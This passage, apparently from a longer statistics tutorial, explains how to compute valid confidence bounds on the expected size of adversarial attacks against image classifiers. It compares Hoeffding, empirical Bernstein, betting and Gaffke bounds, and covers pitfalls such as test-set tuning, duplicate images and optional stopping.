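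The following table gives the 99% margin for three test-set sizes and three of the ranges from the previous section: a threshold of 0.5, the largest size in Kumar and colleagues' adaptive attack, and the full pixel range of CIFAR-10.

| Test inputs n | R = 0.5 | R = 2 | R = 55.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.303 | 8.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.096 | 2.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.0076 | 0.030 | 0.84 |

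The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so a hundred times as many inputs make it ten times smaller.

The last column shows how a valid range can be too wide to be useful. With all 10,000 test images and only the pixel limits, the margin is 0.84. The upper bound in the invented example is then 1.02, which is about four times the average size of an attack that fooled every image.

The failure probability affects the margin much less than the range does, because it enters through a logarithm and then a square root, so there is little reason to settle for low confidence. In the example, the margin is 0.0061 at 95% confidence, 0.0076 at 99%, and 0.0093 at 99.9%.

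### Choosing the number of inputs in advance

Solving the formula for n gives the number of test inputs needed for a margin of at most m:

n ≥ R² ln(1/δ) / (2m²).

For m = 0.01, R = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is 0.25 × 4.605 / 0.0002 ≈ 5,756.5, so the researcher needs 5,757 inputs. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, which is enough. Halving the margin to 0.005 takes about four times as many inputs, or 23,026, which is more than the test set contains. Raising the confidence from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the required number of inputs by only 1.5.

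A wider range requires many more inputs. A margin of 0.01 requires 92,104 inputs with R = 2 and about 71 million with the full pixel range. If the required number is unrealistic, building a tighter cap into the attack usually makes more sense than looking for more images.

This calculation is most useful when the attack is slow. The adaptive attack that Kumar and colleagues run on their protected models tries 16 sizes for each image, with 20 gradient steps at each size and 128 noisy copies of the image at each step. That comes to 40,960 noisy copies per image, which is probably why they evaluate the attack on only 10% of each dataset.

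They don't report the resulting margins, so we calculated them ourselves. If 10% means 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, then a range of R = 2 gives a 99% margin of about 0.096. The full test set would have given 0.030. The attack sizes go up in steps of 0.125, so the margin for 1,000 images is about three quarters of a step.

The margin is 0.096 only for thresholds γ up to 0.5. Above that, the range narrows and the margin falls, to 0.048 at γ = 1 and 0.012 at γ = 4. The smaller margin matters most at high γ, where 0.096 could easily be larger than the average it was added to. At low γ, the attack on the protected models probably needs a somewhat smaller budget than the graph indicates.

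For the other axis, Kumar and colleagues compute a lower bound on the protected models' clean accuracy with the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact probabilities of a count of successes and failures. This method applies because each prediction is either right or wrong. An attack size can take many values, so bounding its expected value requires something like Hoeffding's inequality.

### What 99% confidence means

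Scott and Zimmer emphasize that the probability in Hoeffding's inequality is over the draw of the data. The expected attack size μ is a fixed, unknown number. The test-set average and the upper bound computed from it are random, because a different test set would have given different values. If 1,000 laboratories each drew their own 10,000 images and ran the same attack on the same model, we would expect at most 10 of them to report a bound below μ.

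Once the test set is drawn, the bound μ < 0.1876 is either true or false. Assigning it a probability would require a prior assumption about which values of μ are plausible, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't imply that μ is below 0.1876 with probability 99%.

The 99% describes how often the procedure gives a true bound over all possible test sets, and some of these bounds are more trustworthy than others. For example, suppose R = 0.5 and a test set of 100 inputs has an average attack size of 0.45. The margin is 0.076, so the reported 99% bound is 0.526. This bound is certain to be true, because no attack size can exceed 0.5 and so μ can't either.

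The same distinction matters when a decision depends on such a bound. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a language model on one part of a dataset and keep the rest for a safety test. They compute an upper confidence bound on the expected harmfulness of the model's responses, as scored by a separate model, and accept the language model only if the bound is below a chosen limit. Otherwise the procedure returns "No Solution Found". Their δ is the largest acceptable probability that the procedure returns an unsafe model.

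The test limits the probability that an unsafe model passes, which is different from the probability that a model which passed is unsafe. If training produced only unsafe models, every model that passed would be unsafe, even though the test let very few through. They mainly use Student's t-test, which is exact only when the average is normally distributed, and give Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. As they argue, the t-test is a reasonable approximation for large samples, but its stated confidence isn't guaranteed for every distribution whose values lie in a known range.

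The bound also doesn't limit the attack size for any single input. In the invented example, 30% of the test images have an attack size of 0.2 and another 20% have an attack size of 0.4, so half are above the bound of 0.1876. The only limit on how far the attack might change the next image is the threshold of 0.5.

Finally, the true failure rate is at most 1% and usually far lower, because Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest possible standard deviation. The course notes *Concentration inequalities* give the margin as σ √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which matches the formula above when σ is R/2, the largest standard deviation possible for a quantity confined to an interval of length R. In the example, R/2 is 0.25, while the standard deviation of the 10,000 attack sizes is only 0.125.

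If the population has the same mix of images as the test set, the margin of 0.0076 is about six standard errors, and by a normal approximation the chance of a false bound is below one in a billion. Even if the sizes were 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, which gives the largest possible spread, the chance would be about 0.1%. Most of the slack in this example comes from ignoring how little the attack sizes vary, which sharper inequalities can take into account. The rest comes from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), nobody improved Hoeffding's bounds until 1995, when Talagrand added missing factors to two of them.

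## When a sharper inequality is worth using

Hoeffding's margin allows for the largest possible variance in an interval of length R, R²/4. In the invented example, this is 0.0625, four times the actual variance of 0.0156. A margin proportional to the actual standard deviation could therefore be about half as large.

The alternatives below still require independent test inputs and a known range, but they use more of the information in the data. Unless stated otherwise, each margin is one-sided, at 99% confidence, and calculated for the example's 10,000 attack sizes with R = 0.5. Of these sizes, 10% are 0, 40% are 0.1, 30% are 0.2 and 20% are 0.4. Hoeffding's margin for these data is 0.0076.

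### Using the average

Hoeffding's 1963 paper also contains a sharper bound. The proof in the previous section replaced an exact expression for a two-valued variable with the simpler e^(s²R²/8). Keeping the exact expression leads to a bound based on relative entropy, which measures how far apart two probabilities p and q are:

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Let p be the test-set average divided by R. The upper bound on μ is R times the largest q for which n × KL(p, q) is at most ln(1/δ). No closed formula gives q, but a computer can find it quickly by bisection. In the example, p = 0.36 and q ≈ 0.37465, so the margin is 0.5 × 0.01465 ≈ 0.0073.

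The improvement is small because the average is not far from the middle of the range. A quantity between 0 and 0.5 with mean 0.18 can have a variance of up to 0.18 × 0.32 = 0.0576, which is close to 0.0625, the maximum for any mean in that range. The improvement is much larger when the average is close to one end. If we knew only the pixel limits of CIFAR-10, R would be 55.4. With a mean of 0.18, the variance would then be at most about 9.9, compared with R²/4 = 768, and the margin would fall from 0.84 to 0.11.

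This bound is never higher than Hoeffding's. It needs only the average, n and R, so a reader can compute it from a published average without the individual attack sizes.

### Using the variance

If we knew the true variance σ² of the attack sizes, we could use Bennett's inequality, which gives the margin

√( 2σ² ln(1/δ) / n ) + R ln(1/δ) / (3n).

With σ² = 0.0156 this is 0.0039, about half of Hoeffding's margin. The variance is unknown, however, and the sample variance V may be too low. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, dealt with this by proving a second inequality: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true standard deviation exceeds the sample one by no more than R √(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). They put this upper limit into Bennett's inequality in place of σ. Either inequality can fail, so each gets half of the failure probability, and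 the result is the empirical Bernstein margin

√( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The 7/3 is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from the allowance for the error in V.

In the example, the two terms are 0.0041 and 0.0006, so the margin is 0.0047. The second term is proportional to 1/n, so it is negligible for large test sets but larger than the first for small ones. With 100 inputs and the same mix of sizes, the terms are 0.041 and 0.062, and their sum, 0.103, is worse than Hoeffding's margin of 0.076. The two methods give the same margin at about 310 inputs.

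Even with a large test set, the empirical Bernstein margin isn't always smaller than Hoeffding's. If half of the sizes were 0 and half were 0.5, it would be 0.0088 for 10,000 inputs, which is larger than Hoeffding's. The variance would be at its maximum, so it couldn't offset the use of ln(2/δ) in place of the smaller ln(1/δ). At this sample size, the empirical Bernstein margin is smaller as long as the standard deviation is below about 0.21, or 86% of its maximum.

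### Using the whole distribution of sizes

T. W. Anderson published a different kind of bound in 1969. It starts from the empirical distribution function, which gives, for every value x, the share of observed sizes that are at most x. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ this share exceeds the true share by no more than

ε = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

at every x simultaneously. Anderson's upper bound is the largest mean that a population within this limit could have. To find it, take a fraction ε of the observed sizes, starting with the smallest, and move them to the top of the range.

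In the example ε is 0.0152. Since 10% of the sizes are zero, Anderson's procedure moves 1.52% of the sizes from 0 to 0.5, which adds 0.0152 × 0.5 = 0.0076 to the average. This equals Hoeffding's margin, which is εR. Anderson's bound is lower than Hoeffding's only when fewer than a fraction ε of the sizes are at the bottom of the range. If the smallest sizes were 0.1, the margin would be 0.0152 × 0.4 = 0.0061. A strategic attacker leaves many images unchanged, and each counts as a zero, so Anderson's bound will rarely help with such an attack unless the test set is small. With 100 inputs, ε is 15.2%, which is more than the share of zeros, and the margin is 0.071 instead of Hoeffding's 0.076.

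According to *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*, Anderson's bound is strictly lower than Hoeffding's whenever there are at least three inputs. This holds for the exact value of ε, which here is only about 0.00001 smaller than the formula gives. The paper also describes Anderson's bound as usually much tighter than Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound, unless the variance is tiny and n is large enough. But the paper focuses on small samples. For the 10,000 sizes in the example, the empirical Bernstein bound is clearly better, even though their variance is a quarter of the maximum, which is not tiny.

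### Betting against a candidate mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct bounds from an imaginary game. To test whether μ could equal some number m, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each image in turn that its attack size will be below m. After an image with attack size X_i, her wealth changes by the factor

1 + λ(m − X_i),

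where λ is her stake. She wins when the size is below m and loses when it is above. The stake can be at most 1/(R − m), so that even the largest possible size cannot leave her in debt.

If μ equals m, each factor has an expected value of 1, so the bettor's expected final wealth is also 1. By Markov's inequality, she then has at most a 1% chance of finishing with 100 or more, which makes reaching 100 strong evidence against m. For a fixed stake, her final wealth increases with m, so we can take the smallest m at which she reaches 100 as the upper bound. This bound is below μ only if she would have reached 100 when betting against the true mean, which has a probability of at most 1%.

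The proof of Hoeffding's inequality can be described as the same game, with the gambler's wealth changing by the factor e^(s(m − X_i) − s²R²/8). The margin is then ln(1/δ)/(ns) + sR²/8. In the example, the best stake s is about 0.12, and each term is about 0.0038. With the betting factor and the same stake, the first term is unchanged, but the second becomes roughly half the stake times the actual variance, or 0.0009, for a total of 0.0048. Raising the stake to 0.25, which is close to the best choice for this variance, reduces the total to 0.0038.

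For the simple argument above to apply, the gambler must either fix her stake in advance or adjust it as she goes, using only the images she has already seen. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas develop methods that adjust the stake. *Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) singles out two of them, one of which is a version of the empirical Bernstein bound. Adjusting the stake makes the result depend on the order of the images, so a researcher has to fix that order beforehand.

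Recent work removes this restriction for constant stakes. *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* (Ming, Ramdas and colleagues, 2026) describes an inequality under which the gambler may pick the most profitable constant stake for each m after seeing all the sizes, and her chance of reaching 100 against the true mean is still at most 1%. This bound doesn't depend on the order of the images. It gives 0.0038 in the example and 0.040 with 100 inputs. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) gives a related interval, SymPol, with a closed formula for its endpoints. The comparison by Ming and colleagues implies that SymPol's upper endpoint is never above the optimised betting bound.

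### Gaffke's bound

The sharpest valid bound considered here goes back to a test that Norbert Gaffke proposed in 2005. It can be computed by simulation:

1. Add one extra value, equal to the top of the range, to the n observed attack sizes.
2. Draw n + 1 independent numbers from an exponential distribution and divide each by their sum, which gives random weights that add up to 1.
3. Compute the average of the n + 1 values with these weights.
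4. Repeat the last two steps many times. The 99% upper bound is the number that 99% of the weighted averages do not exceed.

Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) derived the same bound independently in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, and their derivation helps explain it. They sort the observed sizes and consider the share of the population at or below each one. These shares are unknown, but for a continuous distribution they behave like n sorted random numbers between 0 and 1. Many populations are compatible with any given set of shares, and the one with the largest mean makes every size as large as the shares allow. Learned-Miller and Thomas draw the shares at random many times, compute this largest mean each time, and take the 99th percentile of these means.

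This reasoning isn't a proof, because the shares and the observed sizes come from the same sample and are not independent. Learned-Miller and Thomas proved the bound for variables with two possible values, one of them at the top of the range. They conjectured that it holds for all other variables and supported this with simulations. Ming and colleagues report that Vlassis and Thomas proved the full conjecture in 2026.

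The proof requires independent inputs. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (2026) cautions that when the inputs have different expected values, the theorem doesn't bound the average of those values. This limitation doesn't apply when every test image comes from the same population. The proof is very recent, so anyone who prefers a longer-established result can use a betting bound with a stake fixed in advance.

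In the example Gaffke's margin is about 0.0030, and with 100 inputs it is 0.034, less than half of Hoeffding's. Ming and colleagues prove that it is never larger than the margin from the optimised betting bound, and that for large n it approaches the margin of the normal approximation, the usual target for such methods. They call the interval "inadmissible" in their title because another valid rule is never worse and occasionally better. For three or more inputs, however, their improvement affects only exceptional samples, and they don't claim that it makes the interval tighter in general.

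### Why not the normal approximation

Most researchers would probably reach first for the textbook formula, which adds 2.326 standard errors to the average for one-sided 99% confidence. In the example this gives

2.326 × 0.1249 / √10,000 ≈ 0.0029.

The formula assumes that the average is approximately normal and that the sample standard deviation is close to the true one. Both become true as n grows, but no fixed n is large enough for every population, even when the range is known.

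In the earlier example of an attack with rare sizes of 50, μ is about 0.19, but about 13.5% of test sets contain none of the rare cases. In those test sets the average is close to 0.18 and the standard deviation is below 0.2, so the formula gives at most about 0.185, which is below μ. The bound is therefore false at least 13 times as often as it should be. Knowing the pixel limits would not help, because R doesn't appear in the formula. Gaffke's bound, with R = 55.4, would be about 0.206 for a test set like the one in the main example, and the extra value at the top of the range accounts for nearly all of its margin.

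*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) computes exactly how often 95% intervals from the standard formulas contain the true mean, using 3,321 combinations of probabilities for a variable with possible values 0, ½ and 1. With 30 observations, the lowest figure for Student's t, a version of the normal formula adjusted for small samples, was 31.4%. A population in which one value in 80 differs from the rest gives this figure. Thirty draws miss the unusual value with probability (79/80)^30 ≈ 68.6%. All the observations are then identical, the standard deviation is zero, and the interval shrinks to a single wrong number. With 10,000 observations, the same failure is equally likely if the unusual value has a probability of about 1 in 26,500.

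Of the intervals compared that are valid for every distribution, Gaffke's was the narrowest. With 30 observations, its mean width was 0.268, compared with 0.323 for the betting interval, 0.426 for Anderson's, 0.470 for Hoeffding's and 0.847 for the empirical Bernstein interval. The usual formula, Student's t, lacks that guarantee and was only slightly narrower, at 0.251. Abraham wrote the software for Gaffke's interval and recommends it, but anyone can check these figures because they come from enumerating every possible outcome.

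Chittepu and colleagues' safety test for language models shows why researchers may still choose Student's t. Hoeffding's inequality would require known bounds on the harmfulness scores, but the training objective they describe for the scoring model doesn't impose any.

Hoeffding's inequality would also make the test stricter than Student's t does. One of their experiments reserves 4,000 examples for the safety test. If the scores lay in an interval of length 20 with a standard deviation of 3, and δ was 0.1, the margin would be about 0.06 with Student's t and 0.34 with Hoeffding's inequality. A model whose average score was 0.2 below the limit would then pass with Student's t but be rejected with Hoeffding's inequality.

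The drawback of the easier test is that it can miss rare but very harmful responses, which are a natural concern with language models. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to such a response, a test on 4,000 prompts contains no example of it 67% of the time. In their own check, Chittepu and colleagues ran 30 trials with δ = 0.1 and never returned an unsafe model, but this is weak evidence for the bound. Zero failures in 30 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 9.5%. Every candidate model also passed the test and turned out to be safe, so the trials don't show whether the test would stop an unsafe one.

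### Choosing a method

The table compares the margins for the example's mix of sizes. The last column gives the margins for the same 10,000 sizes if only the pixel limits of CIFAR-10 are known.

| Method | Data needed | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 10,000, R = 55.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | average | 0.076 | 0.024 | 0.0076 | 0.84 |
| Relative entropy | average | 0.075 | 0.023 | 0.0073 | 0.11 |
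| Anderson | all sizes | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.0076 | 0.84 |
| Empirical Bernstein | average and variance | 0.103 | 0.019 | 0.0047 | 0.073 |
| Betting, best constant stake | all sizes | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.0038 | 0.026 |
| Gaffke | all sizes | 0.034 | 0.0097 | 0.0030 | 0.026 |
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | average and variance | 0.029 | 0.0092 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |

The last column has the largest differences. The pixel limits gave a useless upper bound of 1.02 with Hoeffding's inequality, but they give about 0.206 with Gaffke's bound or the betting bound. Almost all of the remaining margin is the 0.026 that a group of images missing from the test set could add to μ, as calculated in the section on ranges. A tight cap on the attack is still better, but the bound can now be useful even with a loose one.

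For a strategic attacker with a threshold of 0.5 and 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality is good enough. A sharper method would move each point on Kumar and colleagues' dashed line by less than 0.005, too little to see easily on a graph or to affect a large gap between the curves. Hoeffding's formula is also easy to check, and its margin is known before the attack runs.

A sharper inequality helps more with their adaptive attack on the protected models, because it uses a range of up to 2 and only 10% of each dataset. For 1,000 images, the Hoeffding margin is 0.096. If the sizes had a standard deviation of 0.5, the empirical Bernstein margin would be 0.076, the betting margin about 0.05 and Gaffke's about 0.04.

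A reasonable rule is to start with Hoeffding's margin and compare it with the difference that matters for the conclusion. If the margin is much smaller, there is no need for anything else. If it isn't, the choice depends on the data:

- With several thousand inputs and a standard deviation well below R/2, the empirical Bernstein bound gives most of the improvement and is still a one-line formula.
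- With a few hundred inputs or fewer, or with a range far wider than the typical attack size, Gaffke's bound or a betting bound is worth the extra computation.
- When only the average is available, the relative-entropy bound is the best of these options.

The researcher must choose the method before seeing which one gives the lowest figure. If someone computes both the Hoeffding and the empirical Bernstein bound at 99% confidence and reports the lower one, the reported bound is false whenever either bound is false, so its failure probability can be as high as 2%. Computing each bound at 99.5% would restore the stated confidence, but the margins would be slightly larger. No correction is needed when one bound can never be above the other. For example, Gaffke's bound is never above the optimised betting bound, so reporting the lower of the two is the same as choosing Gaffke's from the start.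 The researcher can still use the variance to choose a method if it comes from images outside the test set, such as those in a pilot run of the attack.

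## What can invalidate the bound

Besides a correct range and margin, a valid bound requires independent test inputs, whether it uses Hoeffding's inequality or one of the sharper alternatives. The researcher must also choose the attack, the threshold and the number of inputs without looking at the attack sizes on those inputs. If any of these conditions fails, the formula still gives a plausible number, so a reader has to look for the fault in the description of the experiment or in the code.

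### Attacks fitted to the test inputs

Suppose an attacker spends a week finding the smallest successful change to each of the 10,000 test images and stores the results in a table. For any other image, the attack runs a quick search. The average size on the test images is 0.18, so the 99% bound is 0.1876, as before, but the average on new images, μ, is 0.25. The bound would be false for every test set the attacker treated this way. A lookup table is an extreme case, but a neural network trained on the test images to generate perturbations can memorise them in much the same way.

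When the attacker fits shared parameters to all the test images, each X_i depends on every test image, so the one step in the proof of Hoeffding's inequality that requires independence fails.

If the attacker adds the same perturbation to every image, the average size is correct even if the perturbation was fitted to the test set, because it has the same size on new images. The test-set accuracy is still misleading, because the perturbation will usually fool the model on a larger share of the images it was fitted to than of new ones.

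Kumar and colleagues ran into this problem in their experiment on "unlearnable" data. In 2021, Hanxun Huang and colleagues had proposed an attack that makes small changes to a dataset before its release, so that a model trained on it does well on other images from the release but badly on clean ones. The attacker optimises the changes together with a proxy classifier, a stand-in for the model someone will later train. Each time the attacker updates the proxy on one batch, they take 20 optimisation steps on the changes to the entire dataset. The change to one image therefore depends, through the proxy, on all the others.

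Although the capped changes need no estimate of their average size, Kumar and colleagues did need a confidence bound on the trained model's accuracy on altered validation images, from which their theorem gives a lower bound on its accuracy on clean ones. That confidence bound requires independence too. They obtained it by dividing CIFAR-10 into four parts:

| Part | Images | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy training | 20,000 | Train the proxy classifier, then discard |
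| Victim training | 20,000 | Alter with the proxy fixed, then train the victim model |
| Validation | 10,000 | Alter with the same fixed proxy, then measure accuracy |
| Test | 10,000 | Leave clean, for the final evaluation only |

After this split, the change to a validation image depends only on that image and the proxy. The proxy is random because it depends on the training images, but the bound still holds. The validation images are conditionally independent given the proxy, so for every possible proxy the bound fails with probability at most δ. Averaging over the possible proxies gives an overall failure probability of at most δ. The same argument applies to attack sizes when the perturbation generator is trained on images separate from the test set, because the attack can then be treated as fixed.

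However, the repair changed the attack. Kumar and colleagues defend the new version with the example of a camera that alters each photograph as it is taken and could only use a proxy trained beforehand. They also report that the modified attack remains highly effective against an undefended model. The defense is reasonable for a camera, but a company that releases a whole dataset at once could still use the joint attack.

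A useful check is whether replacing one test image could alter the change the attack makes to another. Processing images in batches doesn't necessarily have this effect. Kumar and colleagues run the Carlini–Wagner attack on 256 images at a time for speed, which is harmless if the computations for different images don't interact. They would interact if the network used batch normalisation in training mode, which rescales values using averages over the batch.

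### Attacks that learn during the test

Some attacks improve as they process more images, for example by starting each search from the change that worked on the previous image. Each attack size then depends on earlier images but not on later ones, and a version of Hoeffding's inequality still applies.

Let μ_i be the expected size, over the population, of the attack as it stands just before image i. Given the earlier images, that attack is fixed, so Hoeffding's lemma applies to μ_i − X_i. Applying it one image at a time gives the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, with the same margin as before:

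(μ_1 + … + μ_n)/n ≤ test-set average + R √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains that this inequality compares the observations with their conditional expectations μ_i under the adaptive rule. It bounds the average expected size over all the successive attacks, which can be well below the expected size of the last one. If the μ_i rise steadily from 0.10 to 0.26, a bound of 0.1876 is correct for their average of 0.18, but the final attack has an expected size of 0.26.

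The researcher can keep the bound by defining the attack as one that picks one of the n versions at random for each new image. The accuracy measured during the same run estimates the accuracy under this randomized attack. To get a bound for the final version, the researcher has to freeze it and run it on new images.

### Random noise shared across inputs

Many attacks use random noise, including the adaptive attack of Kumar and colleagues. If a researcher resets the random seed before each image, every image gets the same noise. An unusual draw can then make all the attack sizes larger or smaller, so the sizes are not independent.

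If an attack uses the same draw of random noise on every test image, the measured attack sizes are independent once we treat the noise as fixed, because only the images then vary. The bound is therefore valid for the attack with that noise. Suppose half of all noise draws give an attack with an expected size of 0.15 and the other half give 0.21. A researcher who gets the first kind will report an upper bound of about 0.158, which is correct for the attack they ran but is below 0.18, the average over all noise draws.

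An attack with fixed noise is good enough for comparing undefended and protected models. It is a real attack with its own Wasserstein distance, and its point on the graph is valid as long as the accuracy is measured with the same noise. A researcher who wants to bound the average over noise should draw fresh noise for each image, so that the image-noise pairs are independent and the usual formula applies.

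### Repeated and duplicate images

For their certificates against changes in colour, hue and brightness, Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. Their procedure draws an image from the population for each sample and adds random noise to it. CIFAR-10 has only 60,000 images, 10,000 of them in the test set, so some images must have appeared more than once. Kumar and colleagues don't explain how in the paper, though they link to their code.

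The sampling method determines what the 99.9% refers to. If the samples were drawn at random with replacement from the 10,000 test images, they were independent draws from the test set, and the lower bound is valid for accuracy on that set. It would be valid for the population only if each sample had used a new image.

Suppose each test image appeared ten times with different noise, the accuracy was 80%, and the noise rarely changed a prediction. The repeats would add almost no information, so the standard error would be 0.4 percentage points instead of 0.13. The 99.9% margin should then be about 1.2 points, but a calculation that treats all 100,000 samples as independent gives 0.4, which raises the chance of a false bound from 0.1% to about 16%. If the noise often changed the prediction, the repeats would add more information and the error in the margin would be smaller. In both cases, that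 error is less than one percentage point of accuracy, too little to close a large gap between two curves.

The same mistake is possible with attack sizes. Someone who attacks each of 10,000 images ten times and enters n = 100,000 gets a margin of 0.0024 instead of 0.0076. Averaging the ten sizes for each image first fixes this. The averages are independent and lie in the same range, so Hoeffding's inequality applies with n = 10,000.

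The benchmark itself can also contain duplicates. If the test set consists of groups of at most k related images, we can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the group totals. This multiplies the margin by at most √k, assuming that the grouping is fixed and unrelated to the attack sizes. If every image had one duplicate, the margin in the example would rise from 0.0076 to 0.0107. If only 1% of the images belonged to such pairs, it would rise by 0.5%. Groups are more of a concern in datasets such as SVHN, the second dataset that Kumar and colleagues use. It contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers, and digits from the same photograph tend to share lighting and style.

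If the test set contains copies of training images, their attack sizes may differ systematically from those of new images, because the model has already adapted to them. A larger n doesn't fix this. The simplest repair is to search for near-identical pairs across the two sets and remove the copies from the test set. If a known share d of the test images are copies and removing them is impractical, recording each copy's attack size as the top of the range keeps the bound conservative. This raises the average by at most dR, or 0.005 for d = 1% and R = 0.5.

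### One bound for each threshold

Kumar and colleagues compute a separate 99% bound for each threshold γ on their curve, so the 99% confidence doesn't necessarily extend to the whole curve. Each point has at most a 1% chance of being too far to the left. With 20 thresholds, the chance that at least one point is wrong can be as high as 20%. The actual chance is probably much lower, because all the points come from the same images and their errors tend to occur together.

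Researchers need a correction if they make a claim about the whole curve, such as that a gap exists at every budget, or if they pick the most striking point after seeing the results. They don't need one for a single threshold chosen in advance.

The simplest correction is the union bound. The probability that any of k bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, so allowing each bound a failure probability of δ/k keeps the total at most δ. For 20 thresholds, ln(1/δ) is replaced by ln(20/δ) = ln(2,000) ≈ 7.60, and the margin at γ = 0.5 rises from 0.0076 to 0.0097. In the adaptive attack with 1,000 images and R = 2, the margin rises from 0.096 to 0.123.

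A different argument covers every γ at once for the strategic attacker based on the Carlini–Wagner attack. Let M be the size of the change that attack finds on an image, before the attacker applies the threshold. We set M to zero if the model already misclassifies the image, and to infinity if the search fails. Let F(t) be the share of the population with M ≤ t, and F(γ−) the share with M < γ. The model errs under the strategic attacker exactly when M < γ.

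An attack of size M < γ can be written as γ minus the unused part, γ − M. The first part contributes γF(γ−) to the expected attack size. The expected value of the second is the area under F between 0 and γ. Therefore

μ(γ) = γF(γ−) − ∫₀^γ F(t) dt.

This equation has the same form as Mahloujifar and colleagues' formula in the first section. The test-set average satisfies the same equation, with F replaced by Fₙ, the corresponding share of the test set.

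Hoeffding's inequality limits the difference between Fₙ and F at one chosen point. *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) describes the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, already used for Anderson's bound, as the uniform version of this result. In its two-sided form, with probability at least 1 − δ, Fₙ and F differ by no more than

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

at every point simultaneously. The term γF(γ−) can then be off by at most γε, and the area, which has width γ, by at most another γε. So with probability at least 1 − δ, for every γ at once,

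μ(γ) ≤ test-set average at γ + 2γ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

This bound remains valid even if the researcher chooses γ after seeing the results. The following margins are for γ = 0.5, n = 10,000 and 99% confidence:

| Thresholds covered | Method | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1, chosen in advance | Hoeffding | 0.0076 |
| 20, chosen in advance | Union bound | 0.0097 |
| 1,000, chosen in advance | Union bound | 0.0120 |
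| All | Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | 0.0163 |

At this confidence level, the union bound gives the smaller margin for up to 16 million thresholds. It can also cover the values between them, because raising γ never lowers μ(γ), and so a bound at one threshold also holds at every lower one. A researcher could compute bounds at 1,000 closely spaced thresholds and, for any γ in between, use the bound at the next threshold up. The adaptive attack uses a different rule, under which a higher γ means smaller attacks, so the researcher would use the next threshold down.

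The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality has the advantage of also covering the vertical axis. The undefended model's accuracy under attack is 1 − F(γ−), so the same calculation puts every measured accuracy within 1.63 percentage points of the true one, without adding to the failure probability. To bound both axes at 20 thresholds, the union bound has to cover 40 statements, which gives margins of 0.0102 for the attack size and 2.04 points for the accuracy.

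### Tuning the attack on the test set

Attacks have settings such as the step size and the number of steps. If a researcher tries many settings on the test images and reports the lowest average size, that average will tend to be too low, because the selection favours settings that happened to do well on those images.

Suppose the researcher tries 50 settings, all with an expected attack size of 0.18, and reports the one with the lowest average. If each average has a standard error of 0.00125 and the errors are independent, the lowest would typically be about 0.177. Hoeffding's margin of 0.0076 is large enough to cover the difference, although its 99% guarantee no longer applies. Sharper inequalities have smaller margins, so this selection is more likely to make their bounds false. With Gaffke's margin of 0.0030, the reported bound would be false about a third of the time.

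If the researcher listed all 50 settings in advance, the union bound restores the guarantee with a margin of 0.0103. If the researcher instead sets aside 2,000 images for tuning and computes the bound on the remaining 8,000, the margin is 0.0085, however many settings they try. This is smaller than the union bound's margin when there are more than three settings. Tuning on images from outside the test set, such as part of the training data, doesn't increase the margin.

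Choosing the attack's settings separately for each image does not invalidate the bound. An attack that tries 50 settings on an image and keeps the smallest successful change is still one fixed attack, because its result on that image doesn't depend on the other images. The Carlini–Wagner attack's binary search for the constant c is an example.

Kumar and colleagues guard against a similar bias in their adaptive attack. They use 100 noise draws to choose the attack size for an image and a separate 100 to measure the final accuracy. Reusing the first set would make the attack look too strong, because the rule tends to select sizes at which those draws happened to cause many errors.

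Readers can rarely see tuning on the test set directly, but unusual settings with no explanation are a warning sign, especially if the paper mentions no validation images. The default settings of a public attack library are more reassuring. Kumar and colleagues used such defaults for the Carlini–Wagner attack, except for the batch size. But even popular defaults may have been influenced by the test images, because researchers have developed models and attacks on the same few benchmarks for years. No formula can correct for this unrecorded influence, so the only full remedy is to collect new images.

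### Stopping when the figure looks good

Suppose a researcher wants to show that μ is below 0.2. She attacks 1,000 images, computes the 99% bound, and stops if it is below 0.2. Otherwise she attacks another 1,000 and checks again, up to 10,000 images in total. Each bound has at most a 1% chance of being false, but she may check ten of them, so the chance that she stops at a false one can be as high as 10%. According to *PRoA* (2022), which estimates robustness by repeated sampling, the usual concentration inequalities don't hold when the number of samples is random.

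*ProTIP* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) estimates how often an image generator's output stays essentially the same when random typing errors are made in a prompt. It uses an inequality that allows sampling to stop as soon as a lower bound on that share reaches a target, such as 80%. In one example, the bound reached the target after 78 altered prompts. The ordinary Hoeffding bound did not reach the target with 50 prompts. It did with 200, which was 122 more than *ProTIP* needed.

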